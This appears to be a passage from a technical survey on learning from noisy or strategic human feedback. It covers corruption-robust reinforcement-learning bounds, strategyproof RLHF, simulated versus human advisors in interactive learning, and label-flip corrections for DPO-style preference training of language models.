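| Coverage assumption | Bound on lost reward |
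|---|---|
| Uniform coverage of all the features | H³√d · ε^(1−o(1)), or nearly proportional to ε |
| Low relative condition number, a much weaker condition | H²d√ε + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)ε^(1/4) |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | H²d^(3/2)√ε |

Cutting the corrupted share from 8% to 0.5% reduces the first bound to about an eighth of its value and the third to a quarter, but only halves the ε^(1/4) term in the second. All three bounds also grow at least as fast as the square of the episode's length, while the total reward available grows only linearly. For long episodes, a bound can therefore exceed the most reward the learner could lose.

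A guarantee can also hold when most advisors are dishonest, if the designer rates some items too. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies how to find the best fraction β of a large collection of items from people's ratings. A fraction α of the raters are reliable and make independent errors, while the rest may collude and give any ratings. If α is below a half, the dishonest raters can imitate a group of honest raters with different opinions. Nothing in these ratings shows which group is honest, so the designer uses ratings of their own to decide.

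Reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a large group. If α is 0.2, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the designer can compare each with a few ratings of their own. To come within ε of the best possible average quality with 99% probability, it is enough for the numbers of ratings to grow as

each rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴)

the designer: log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

Here ε is the permitted loss of quality, not a share of corrupted data. When there are as many items as raters, neither the work each rater does nor the work the designer does depends on the number of raters. Halving α multiplies each rater's work by eight but barely changes the designer's. The guarantee covers choosing items from a fixed collection, so it does not extend directly to a learner whose actions determine what it sees next.

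### Advisors with their own goals

An advisor may mislead the learner to get a policy that suits them better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers k advisors who each want something different, and a learner that tries to maximise their average satisfaction. C has no clear meaning in this setting because the advisors do not share an optimal policy.

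In their model, each advisor's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and an advisor may answer as if its weights were different. They show that a single strategic advisor can ruin an existing method that maximises average satisfaction. In their example, one advisor disagrees strongly with the rest and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if honesty is always each advisor's best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method with k advisors can fall short of the best average satisfaction by at least (k−1)/k on their scale, however much data it has. In the worst case, it achieves at most 1/k of the best average, or 20% with five advisors. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or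 always choose between the same two options. Either can be terrible for everyone else.

They avoid this result by assuming that the learner can adjust the average level of each feature independently. The learner can then take the median of the advisors' weights for each feature. Suppose five advisors give a feature weights of −1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. If the first advisor exaggerates its weight to −10, the mean falls from 0.14 to −1.66, but the median stays at 0.4.

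The learner has to estimate these weights from n comparisons per advisor, so their method considers a range of plausible weights for each person. It calculates the medians these could produce and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. With high probability, an advisor's gain from lying is at most proportional to

κ√(d/n)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is larger when the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the possible gain. If the advisors are honest, or follow a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do, the loss in average satisfaction is at most of the order of

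√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy alone. More advisors reduce the first term because the median moves closer to the mean, but they increase the second. Doubling the number of advisors requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

The guarantee against lying applies to one advisor acting alone. If three of the five advisors in the example agreed to report a weight of −10, the median would be −10.

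## Simulated advisors compared with real people

Most of the advisors in the experiments so far, honest or not, were programs. Experimenters can set a program's accuracy exactly, but its mistakes may not resemble a person's.

### Building a simulated advisor

The usual simulated advisor needs a solution to the task before the learner starts. The experimenter either marks the best action in every state by hand, as Griffith and colleagues did for their small games, or trains a reinforcement learner and stores its policy. The advisor then responds to each of the learner's moves in three steps:

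1. It stays silent with probability 1 − L.
2. Otherwise, it compares the move with the stored action and chooses "right" if they match and "wrong" if they differ.
3. It reverses that label with probability 1 − C.

If a simulated advisor labels each move with probability L = 0.5 and each label is correct with probability C = 0.8, it gives about 500 labels over 1,000 moves, and about 100 of them are wrong. An advisor that gives action advice names the stored action instead of labelling the move, and names a different action when it errs.

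In Griffith and colleagues' experiments, a person giving advice in place of the program would have had to watch 150,000 games to produce a single learning curve. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) lists other difficulties with human trials: they are expensive, participants differ from one another, and people who take part twice bring what they learned the first time, which makes it hard to compare two algorithms fairly. The paper recommends simulated users for preliminary tests, but not as a replacement for people. Simulated users work only on tasks that someone has already solved.

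### One stored policy against 26 people

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested Advise with 26 people on two Pac-Man boards. The participants watched recordings of games the experimenters had played, and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated advisor labelled the same moves by comparing them with one policy that always won. Advise then used each set of labels, with Ĉ at 0.7, to guide a Q-learner through 1,000 games. The table shows the average score over those games.

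| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated advisor | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the program to do better than people. But the program marked any move that differed from its own policy as wrong, even if the move was another way to win, whereas people could approve of several good strategies.

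The published margins of error for the people without instructions, about 1 and 4 points, were calculated as if all 780 training runs were independent, although each person's labels guided 30 of them. If only the 26 people count as independent, the margins grow to at most about 6 and 23 points, still smaller than the gaps of 18 and 41 points between the people and the program. However, the experiment used only one stored policy, and advice from another winning policy might have worked better or worse.

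The result shows a problem with measuring C against a stored policy. If two of four moves lead to a win and the program stores only one of them, its nominal C is 1, but it judges only three of the four moves correctly. An experimenter who scored people against the same policy would count their praise for the other winning move as an error and underestimate their C.

### Praise for the next move

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Participants sent it rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The researchers told participants that the rewards were feedback and that they could not tell the robot what to do.

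Many people tried to use rewards to tell the robot what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf in front of the robot, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object the robot had last used.

Advise treats every label as a judgement on the last action. Suppose an advisor judges moves correctly 95% of the time, but a fifth of their labels are hints about the next move, and these hints match the quality of the last move only half the time. The measured C is then 0.86, which is too low for the judgements and too high for the hints.

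Participants also praised more than they criticised, with positive rewards making up 69.8% of the total on average. Most did this even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have stopped criticising it because it didn't visibly react.

An advisor who praises too generously violates the assumption that errors are equally likely on good and bad moves. For example, an advisor might call 95% of good moves "right", but also 40% of bad ones. A "right" label should then multiply the odds that a move is good by 2.4, and a "wrong" label should divide them by 12. If half of the moves are good, the measured C is 0.775, which gives both labels a factor of 3.4. That factor is too high for praise and too low for criticism. For the same advisor, C also rises from 0.67 when a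 fifth of the learner's moves are good to 0.88 when four-fifths are.

Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback as training went on, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realised that it was helping. A simulated advisor with a constant L doesn't reproduce this increase. The increase doesn't bias C by itself, but it means that more of the feedback arrives when the learner needs it less.

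### What silence means

Some people give no feedback after good moves, and others give none after bad ones. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats appearing at the edges of a screen. The experimenters knew the right direction each time, so they could check how often each person responded to right and wrong moves. The table gives the number of training sessions by the kind of move that received feedback more than half the time. The paid participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and their figures combine three studies that also used other characters in place of the dog.

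| Moves that usually received feedback | Volunteers | Paid participants |
|---|---|---|
| Both right and wrong | 93 | 446 |
| Right only | 125 | 59 |
| Wrong only | 6 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 10 |

Over half of the volunteers' sessions relied mainly on praise, compared with 11% of the paid participants' sessions. The experimenters had recruited some volunteers from dog-training communities, where trainers often use only rewards. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience training dogs were more likely to rely on praise.

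Loftin and colleagues model such strategies with three parameters. The advisor misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent with probability s⁺ after judging a move right, and stays silent with probability s⁻ after judging it wrong. This gives

P(silence | right move) = (1−ε)s⁺ + εs⁻

P(silence | wrong move) = εs⁺ + (1−ε)s⁻

Suppose an advisor mostly praises, with ε = s⁺ = 0.1 and s⁻ = 0.9. Silence then follows 18% of right moves and 82% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that a move was wrong by about 4.6, while an explicit label shifts the odds by a factor of 9. Advise ignores silence, so each time the advisor gives no feedback, it discards about two-thirds as much evidence as a label provides, measured in log-odds.

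Ignoring silence also distorts the estimate of C. After a wrong move, this advisor usually withholds correct criticism but expresses mistaken praise. Only 79% of the explicit labels are correct when the learner makes the right move a quarter of the time, compared with 98% when it does so 90% of the time. The advisor's judgement is 90% accurate throughout, and each explicit label deserves the same weight, so the estimate is too low early in training and too high later.

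Participants in Cederborg and colleagues' study gave no feedback on about 30% of moves. Learning improved when Advise treated this silence as "good", even with labels from people who had been told that Pac-Man would treat it as "bad". This seems to conflict with Loftin and colleagues' volunteers, whose silence more often followed a mistake. But Cederborg and colleagues also found that labelling every recorded move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad", because the recorded play was better than random. Their result may therefore reflect the quality of the recorded games more than what people meant by silence.

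A learner can estimate the meaning of silence separately for each advisor. Loftin and colleagues' I-SABL, the method called ISABL in the comparison with ABLUF, does this from how the advisor responds to moves already known from explicit feedback to be right or wrong. In one volunteer study, a simpler version that ignored silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numerical reward. In a second study, I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps than the simpler version to learn the whole task, though not to learn half or three-quarters of it. Nearly all the sessions in that study relied on praise or included both kinds of feedback, with praise by far the more common, so the advantage would probably be smaller with the paid participants.

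Explicit feedback was wrong 8.5% of the time among the volunteers and 3.4% in the first paid study. These rates correspond to C values of about 0.92 and 0.97, much higher than the 0.55 to 0.8 in many simulations. However, the task was easy, with one obvious direction for each rat. Some mistakes came from the interface, and one participant reported repeatedly pressing the wrong button.

### Praise for improvement

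The trainer described earlier, who praises a second-best action and later criticises it, is an example from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. The paper also tested whether people behave this way. Participants on Mechanical Turk watched a virtual dog walk to a yellow square and rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog was supposed to reach the square quickly without crossing any green ones.

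The experimenters had programmed all the dog's movements. In the first two runs, some participants saw it cross the green squares, some saw it take a safe detour, and others saw it take the shortest safe route. In the third run, all participants saw it take the detour. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that run, which was the same for everyone.

| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
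|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to approve of the step when it improved on earlier behaviour and to disapprove otherwise. The paper proposes that feedback resembles the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the value of the learner's current policy:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

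This explains why the first group differs from the other two, but not the ratings in the second group. When a dog repeats its usual detour, the step has an advantage of zero, yet people rated it well below zero. They may also have been punishing the lack of progress.

In the fixed-C model, a label depends only on whether the move is optimal. The first step of the detour is not optimal, so praise for it counts as an error. An advisor who praises improvement will seem unreliable while the learner performs poorly and more reliable as it gets better. If the learner averages over all the labels, its estimate of C will be too low late in training.

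### Labels that arrive late

People may know the right advice but not give it in time. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) compared ten people who labelled an agent's actions right or wrong with ten who recommended actions to it. The agent had to drive an underpowered car up a hill by building up speed. The experimenters explained the best strategy to all participants beforehand and gave them half a second to respond to each step.

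The people who named actions were almost twice as accurate as those who labelled actions right or wrong. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the labels can't have been correct much more than half the time, which is about as accurate as random guessing. Bignold and colleagues suggest that delay was the main cause. The best direction usually stays the same from one step to the next, so "go right" is often still correct when it arrives late. An untrained car keeps changing its action, so a late "wrong" often applies to a different action from the one the person meant. Errors in named actions were most common in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, which supports this explanation.

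Advise assumes that each label is attached to the move the person was judging. When labels arrive late, the measured C underestimates the accuracy of the person's judgement, although it correctly describes the labels as the learner receives them. Lowering Ĉ would make the learner ignore these labels, whereas matching each one to an earlier move could recover the information. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* does this matching for a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds. People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, so a label refers to a decision about 6 to 24 steps earlier. Loftin and colleagues' dog made only one decision every two seconds, which may partly explain why its trainers were so much more accurate.

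The form of advice may also affect how long people keep giving it. People who named actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as people who gave labels (p = 0.037) and used almost twice as many of their opportunities (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues call both differences significant, but only by using a threshold of 0.1146, which equals one of their own p-values. The two groups also trained different learners, and the car always obeyed a named action, whereas a label only changed its reward by 1. People who named actions may therefore have kept going because they could see their advice working.

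About 66% of the right-or-wrong labels were positive, close to the share in the cake-baking study. A realistic simulation would therefore need to include at least a delay and a bias towards praise, in addition to C and L.

### Richer simulations

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* lists seven human characteristics that a simulated advisor could have: accuracy, availability, delay, a bias towards praise or criticism, changing goals, preconceptions about the learner, and uneven knowledge of the task. A designer can build such an advisor by copying how often real users give each response, writing fixed rules, or using a random process that changes over time.

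The paper also gives three principles for judging a simulated user: it should do only what the intended users would do, be capable of everything they might do, and vary as they do, including occasional odd behaviour. The paper's demonstration models only accuracy and availability, so it covers a small part of this proposal.

For pairwise preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built six simulated advisors that compare short clips of a learner's behaviour:

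| Advisor | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Usually prefers the better clip, but makes more errors when the clips are close |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls it a tie if the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it |

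The stochastic advisor follows the logistic model that Ghosal and colleagues used, with β at 1. It chooses the worse clip 27% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, but 5% when they differ by 3. An estimate of C based on easy comparisons would therefore be too high for close ones. Skipped questions and ties can also make the estimate too high, because they remove difficult comparisons from the record.

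The short-sighted advisor makes a different kind of error, giving the same wrong answer every time it sees the same pair. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the total weight, so the advisor may prefer a clip that starts badly and ends well. A learner that measured C by whether answers were repeatable would overestimate it.

The threshold for ties changes as the learner improves. *RIME* (2024), which uses the same kinds of advisor, sets it at a tenth of the average reward that the current policy earns over a clip of the same length. If the learner earns an average of 30 points per clip, clips that differ by less than 3 points are tied. When the average rises to 60, the threshold rises to 6. The same two clips can therefore receive a clear preference early in training and a tie later.

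Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skipping and equal advisors, but often did badly with the mistaken and stochastic ones. On the harder walking task, the skipping and equal advisors were more useful than the oracle, which suggests that forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips can do more harm than leaving the question unanswered.

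Each of these advisors has only one weakness, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they may not closely match any real person. Their code lets researchers combine the weaknesses but does not include delayed answers or hints about future behaviour.

### Whether the rankings hold with people

Researchers use simulations largely to decide which algorithm is better, so a simulation can be unrealistic and still useful if it ranks algorithms correctly. Cederborg and colleagues found that Advise outperformed an unaided Q-learner whether people or a program supplied the labels. They did not include action biasing, control sharing or reward shaping, so their study does not test the rankings that Griffith and colleagues obtained by simulation.

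The ABLUF study by He and colleagues is a more direct test, because ABLUF beat the same two methods with both people and simulated advisors. However, methods can rank differently with the two kinds of advisor. LUNAA without its behavioural score beat a fixed schedule of declining trust when the advice came from recordings of people, but not when it came from a simulated advisor that always made the same mistake.

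Advise may have a smaller advantage with people than it had in Griffith and colleagues' simulations. The simulated labels fitted its assumptions exactly, because they were independent, arrived on time and always concerned the last move. Late labels and hints would also harm the other methods, so it is hard to predict which method's performance would fall most.

Researchers could record people's labels once and then train every algorithm on the same recordings. Cederborg and colleagues used recordings from 26 people for 780 training runs in one condition alone. This approach keeps people's real mistakes and allows many repetitions, but recorded advisors can't respond to the learner's progress, so testing the effect of praise for improvement would still require people to watch the learner as it trains.

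## Label-flip models of annotator error in language-model training

Developers of language models usually collect advice as comparisons. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an advisor, called an annotator in this field, picks the better one. Open-ended prompts have no environmental reward to check the choice against, so developers have to use the same labels to estimate both what people want and how often the labels are wrong.

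### From choices to a trained model

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a reward and makes the choice depend on the difference m = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is the logistic model that Ghosal and colleagues used, with the rationality coefficient set to 1. In the original training procedure, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict the choices by minimising −ln σ(m). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for diverging too far from its starting version, called the reference model.

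Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Under that penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for r gives β ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, leaving

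m = β[ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))]

Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the choices. With β at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B has an m of 0.14. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that the DPO paper came out in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce the full procedure, and that it took people until about that autumn to find data and settings that worked.

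### Three ways to allow for flips

Standard DPO has no term for mistakes other than the randomness in σ(m). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, add label-flip noise, which reverses each recorded choice with probability ε:

P(A recorded as preferred) = (1−ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)

Here 1−ε plays the part of C. Deep Policy Shaping used the same formula for right-or-wrong labels, with y in place of σ(m).

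Suppose the model favours the recorded choice by m = 1 and ε is 0.2. The loss for the label as recorded is −ln σ(1), or 0.313, and the loss for the reversed label is −ln σ(−1), or 1.313. There are three ways to use them:

- The flip likelihood takes −ln of the probability above, which gives 0.448.
- Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses (1−ε)·loss(as labelled) + ε·loss(reversed), which gives 0.513.
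- Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, uses [(1−ε)·loss(as labelled) − ε·loss(reversed)]/(1−2ε), which gives −0.020.

The negative loss is deliberate, because it lets the robust loss average out to the loss on a clean label. For this pair, the robust loss is −0.020 if the label is correct and 1.647 if it is flipped. At a 20% flip rate, the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which equals the loss on a clean label. The conservative loss averages 0.633.

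This bias affects what the model learns. Suppose people would choose A 90% of the time if nothing went wrong, and flips then reverse a fifth of the labels, so that 74% favour A. With many labels on the pair, the methods settle on different preferences:

| Method | Learned preference for A | Learned m |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO | 90% | 2.20 |
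| Flip likelihood | 90% | 2.20 |

Conservative DPO moves the estimate further from the true preference, because the noisy labels already understate that preference and mixing in the reversed loss has the same effect as flipping another fifth of them. It still keeps the two answers in the right order, and it prevents a single label from making the model overconfident. Training on one label stops when m reaches ln((1−ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here and is the same as the log-odds weight in Advise.

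Chowdhury and colleagues also count the flip likelihood as biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the clean loss. However, its minimum is still at the correct parameters when ε equals the true flip rate.

### Why the robust correction becomes unstable

The table above assumes many labels on each pair. With only one label per pair, the robust loss has no minimum. As m grows, the loss for the recorded label shrinks towards zero while the subtracted term keeps growing, so a flexible model can always lower its loss by predicting a stronger preference.

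The next table gives the pull of one label on m during training, with ε = 0.2. A negative value means the label pushes m back towards zero.

| Model's m for the recorded choice | Standard DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Flip likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Robust DPO gives the most weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, which are the most likely to be flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this moves the model faster in the wrong direction when a label is wrong, but most labels are correct, so it also moves the model faster in the right direction on average. The flip likelihood gives almost no weight to a label that the model contradicts by a margin of 5. That works well if the model is right, but if the model has confidently learned something false,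 the flip likelihood also gives almost no weight to the labels that could correct it.

The weight robust DPO gives each example's gradient never falls below ε/(1−2ε), which is 0.33 when the flip rate ε is 0.2, 2 when it is 0.4 and 24.5 when it is 0.49. A lower learning rate can compensate for the larger steps, but it can't recover the information lost when flipped labels cancel correct ones. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1−2ε)², so training takes about 2.8 times as many labels as with clean data at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times as many at 0.4 and 2,500 times as many at 0.49.

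Overestimating ε is also risky. If 74% of the labels favour A and the designer sets ε to 0.3, robust DPO's target preference for A is 110%, which is unreachable, so training increases m without limit. The flip likelihood also favours increasing m without limit in this case, though its gradient shrinks as m grows. Assuming a less accurate advisor makes the learner more cautious in Advise but more extreme here, because attributing more of the disagreement to flips implies a stronger underlying preference.

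Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes a known ε, and they suggest tuning it by cross-validation. In their main test, GPT-2 large completed film reviews from their first 20 tokens, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They flipped labels with probability 0.4. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as standard DPO trained on clean labels. With the noisy labels, standard DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. On Anthropic's public dialogue comparisons, with ε at 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for standard DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

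A later comparison in *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable to robust DPO. It used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and the results are corrected for the advantage of longer answers. Llama-3-8B won 40.8% of comparisons after standard DPO, 41.3% with label smoothing (the conservative loss) and 37.3% after robust DPO. The training data had no added flips, so its errors may not have followed the even, random pattern that robust DPO assumes.

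### Corrupted labels as rare outliers

R³M, the method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, needs no flip rate. It adds the shift δ described earlier to each comparison's m, and a penalty of λ|δ| in the loss keeps most shifts at zero. The best shift is

δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − m, 0)

With λ at 0.3, labels that the model favours by more than 0.85 get no shift. A label that the model contradicts by 5 gets a shift of 5.85, which reduces its pull from 0.99 to 0.3. The penalty caps the pull of every label at λ, so R³M limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't remove or reverse it.

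The guarantee depends on corrupted labels being rare. The bound on the squared error in the learned reward includes a term proportional to s/n, where n is the number of comparisons and s is the number that are corrupted. As n grows, this term vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. If advisors get a fifth of their answers wrong however many they give, the term stays constant.

The robot experiments in the same paper show how much it matters which comparisons are mislabelled. At the highest noise setting, with noise that mostly affected close comparisons, the simulated HalfCheetah robot still earned 79% of the return available with the true reward, and 89% with R³M. When another noise model reversed the clearest comparisons, about a quarter of the labels, the robot earned 9%, and 21% with R³M.

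With Llama-2 7B, R³M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% in dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% in summarisation. Claude 3 Sonnet judged responses to 800 prompts per task, so each gain is less than two standard errors if the win rates are independent.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) addresses the case where the share of wrong labels stays fixed. The method gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, which replaces 1−ε in the flip likelihood. A weight of 1 means full trust, 0.5 makes the label uninformative and 0 reverses it. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1 but stops increasing beyond a certain point, so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can reach 0. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, the method finds the right direction of preference even with a fixed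 share of flips, if its first fit points roughly the right way. They need this condition because reversing every label and replacing every w with 1−w leaves the objective unchanged, the same ambiguity as between C and 1−C.

A language model's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels in its fine-tuning data rose from 10% to 30%. It was higher than that of standard DPO on clean labels, so part of the gain probably has little to do with the added flips.

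Luo and colleagues also calculate how well any method could identify a flip from a single label. Even if the method knew the true m, and flips were as likely as not, it would be wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|m|)

This is 27% when m is 1, 5% when m is 3 and 0.7% when m is 5. A method can detect reversed labels when the comparison is clear, but hardly at all when it is close.

### Flips or a weak preference

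Estimates of the flip rate can differ widely for the same data. R³M gave a nonzero shift to 1.2% of Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in that collection are noisy. The gap is so large that the two figures probably measure different things.

Part of the difficulty is that flips and weak preferences produce the same labels. If 80% of advisors choose A, any of these explanations fits:

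| Flip rate ε | Preference for A without flips | m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 1.95 |
| 0.15 | 92.9% | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 100% | Unlimited |

The explanations require different training. In the first row the model should prefer A mildly, and in the last it should always choose A. Weak preferences can look like annotator error even when no labels are flipped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model with no flips, and 33.6% of them still differed from the choice with the higher reward.

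Comparisons that share answers can help show whether labels have been flipped. Suppose advisors prefer A to B and B to C, each 80% of the time. If there are no flips, the two values of m add up, and advisors should prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the preferences are clear and a fifth of the labels are flipped, that figure should stay at 80%. Under the sequential test used earlier, with odds of 19 to 1, about 20 to 35 labels comparing A and C would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

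That test relies on the Bradley-Terry model being correct. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a comparison can be hard either because the answers are close or because an important difference is difficult to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference a careful advisor would see, β is the attention the comparison receives (not the β in DPO), and η is a bias towards one answer. If attention varies between pairs, the values of m are no longer additive.

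The resulting fit can even rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best answer and C the worst, but C's fault is easy to see only beside B. Advisors choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins. B therefore comes first, with 1.20 wins per round of three comparisons to A's 1.10, although the majority was right on every pair.

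Xing proves that choices alone cannot generally separate reward, attention and bias. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, he found more circular preferences than sampling noise could explain. In a separate perceptual task, response times carried information that single choices did not about the size of the difference. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses information besides the choice to learn preference strength.

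A flexible reward model can also overfit, learning to predict the wrong labels it was trained on. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) therefore fits the reward on four-fifths of its comparisons and estimates the flip rate from the rest. It reports that estimates from the training comparisons are too low. The method can identify the flip rate only if it is below one half.

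### What repeated labels and identities add

A hundred labels on one pair would measure the 80% agreement precisely but would not show whether flips or a weak preference caused it. Knowing who gave each label is more useful, because weak preferences will divide careful advisors on the same pairs, while a careless advisor will make errors across pairs, including those on which everyone else agrees.

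Cao and colleagues' RE-PO uses identities by replacing 1−ε with a separate reliability η for each advisor. It alternates between two steps, as Yamagata and colleagues' estimator does:

1. It calculates the probability w that each label is correct. If p is the model's current probability for the recorded choice, then w = pη/(pη + (1−p)(1−η)).
2. It trains the language model on the recorded label with weight w and on the reversed label with weight 1−w, and moves each advisor's η towards the average w of their labels.

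Suppose the model gives the recorded choice a probability p of 0.3. The label is probably correct if the advisor's η is 0.9 (w = 0.79), but probably wrong if η is 0.6 (w = 0.39). When the model gives both choices equal probability (p = 0.5), w equals η. The training step then works like conservative DPO, and the label provides no evidence about the advisor.

Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the advisor's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. Such a model could independently check the labels, but producing one is the purpose of training. The researchers start from models already trained to follow instructions, and warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

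MultiPref, a public dataset with labels from 227 identified advisors, provides a realistic test. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% and the smaller Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%. On other data without advisor identities, Mistral gained 7 points when η started at 0.9 but only 2 to 3 points when it started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99. The starting value should have mattered less if the estimates had converged, so either they had not converged or the scores vary this much between runs.

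Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid and Skene's model to MultiPref before training. They allow three answers (A, B or a tie), infer the true answer for each pair, drop the ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable advisors disagree. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%, but was 35.8% without the reliability estimates, so nearly all of the gain depended on them.

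Huang and colleagues' model also classed more pairs as ties than simple pooling of the labels did. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, another public dataset. Many labels that a flip model would treat as errors on clear comparisons may therefore be forced choices between equally good answers.

The average reliability was 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2. These figures are not values of C, because they average over three possible answers and a guesser would score a third. The lowest scores on MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. MultiPref has at least two labels on each of its 10,461 pairs, so the average advisor gave at least 92 labels. By the earlier calculation, a check that is right 70% of the time needs about 89 labels to detect that an advisor with a claimed accuracy of 0.8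 is guessing. The check could therefore do this for the average advisor, but not for those who labelled few pairs.

HelpSteer2 does not identify its advisors, so Huang and colleagues grouped labels by their position in each list. They found differences between the six positions, but the positions may not correspond to six people.

### Errors in real datasets

Published noise rates for real preference data are mostly high. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise above 20% in many datasets, and Cao and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40%. Both figures include some disagreement that is not error.

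Models can learn from very noisy labels. A reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) scored 84% on the benchmark RewardBench after training on the original labels, and 76% after the experimenters replaced half of them with random ones. The model learned from graded preferences, such as "slightly better", and systematically shifting the grades made little difference.

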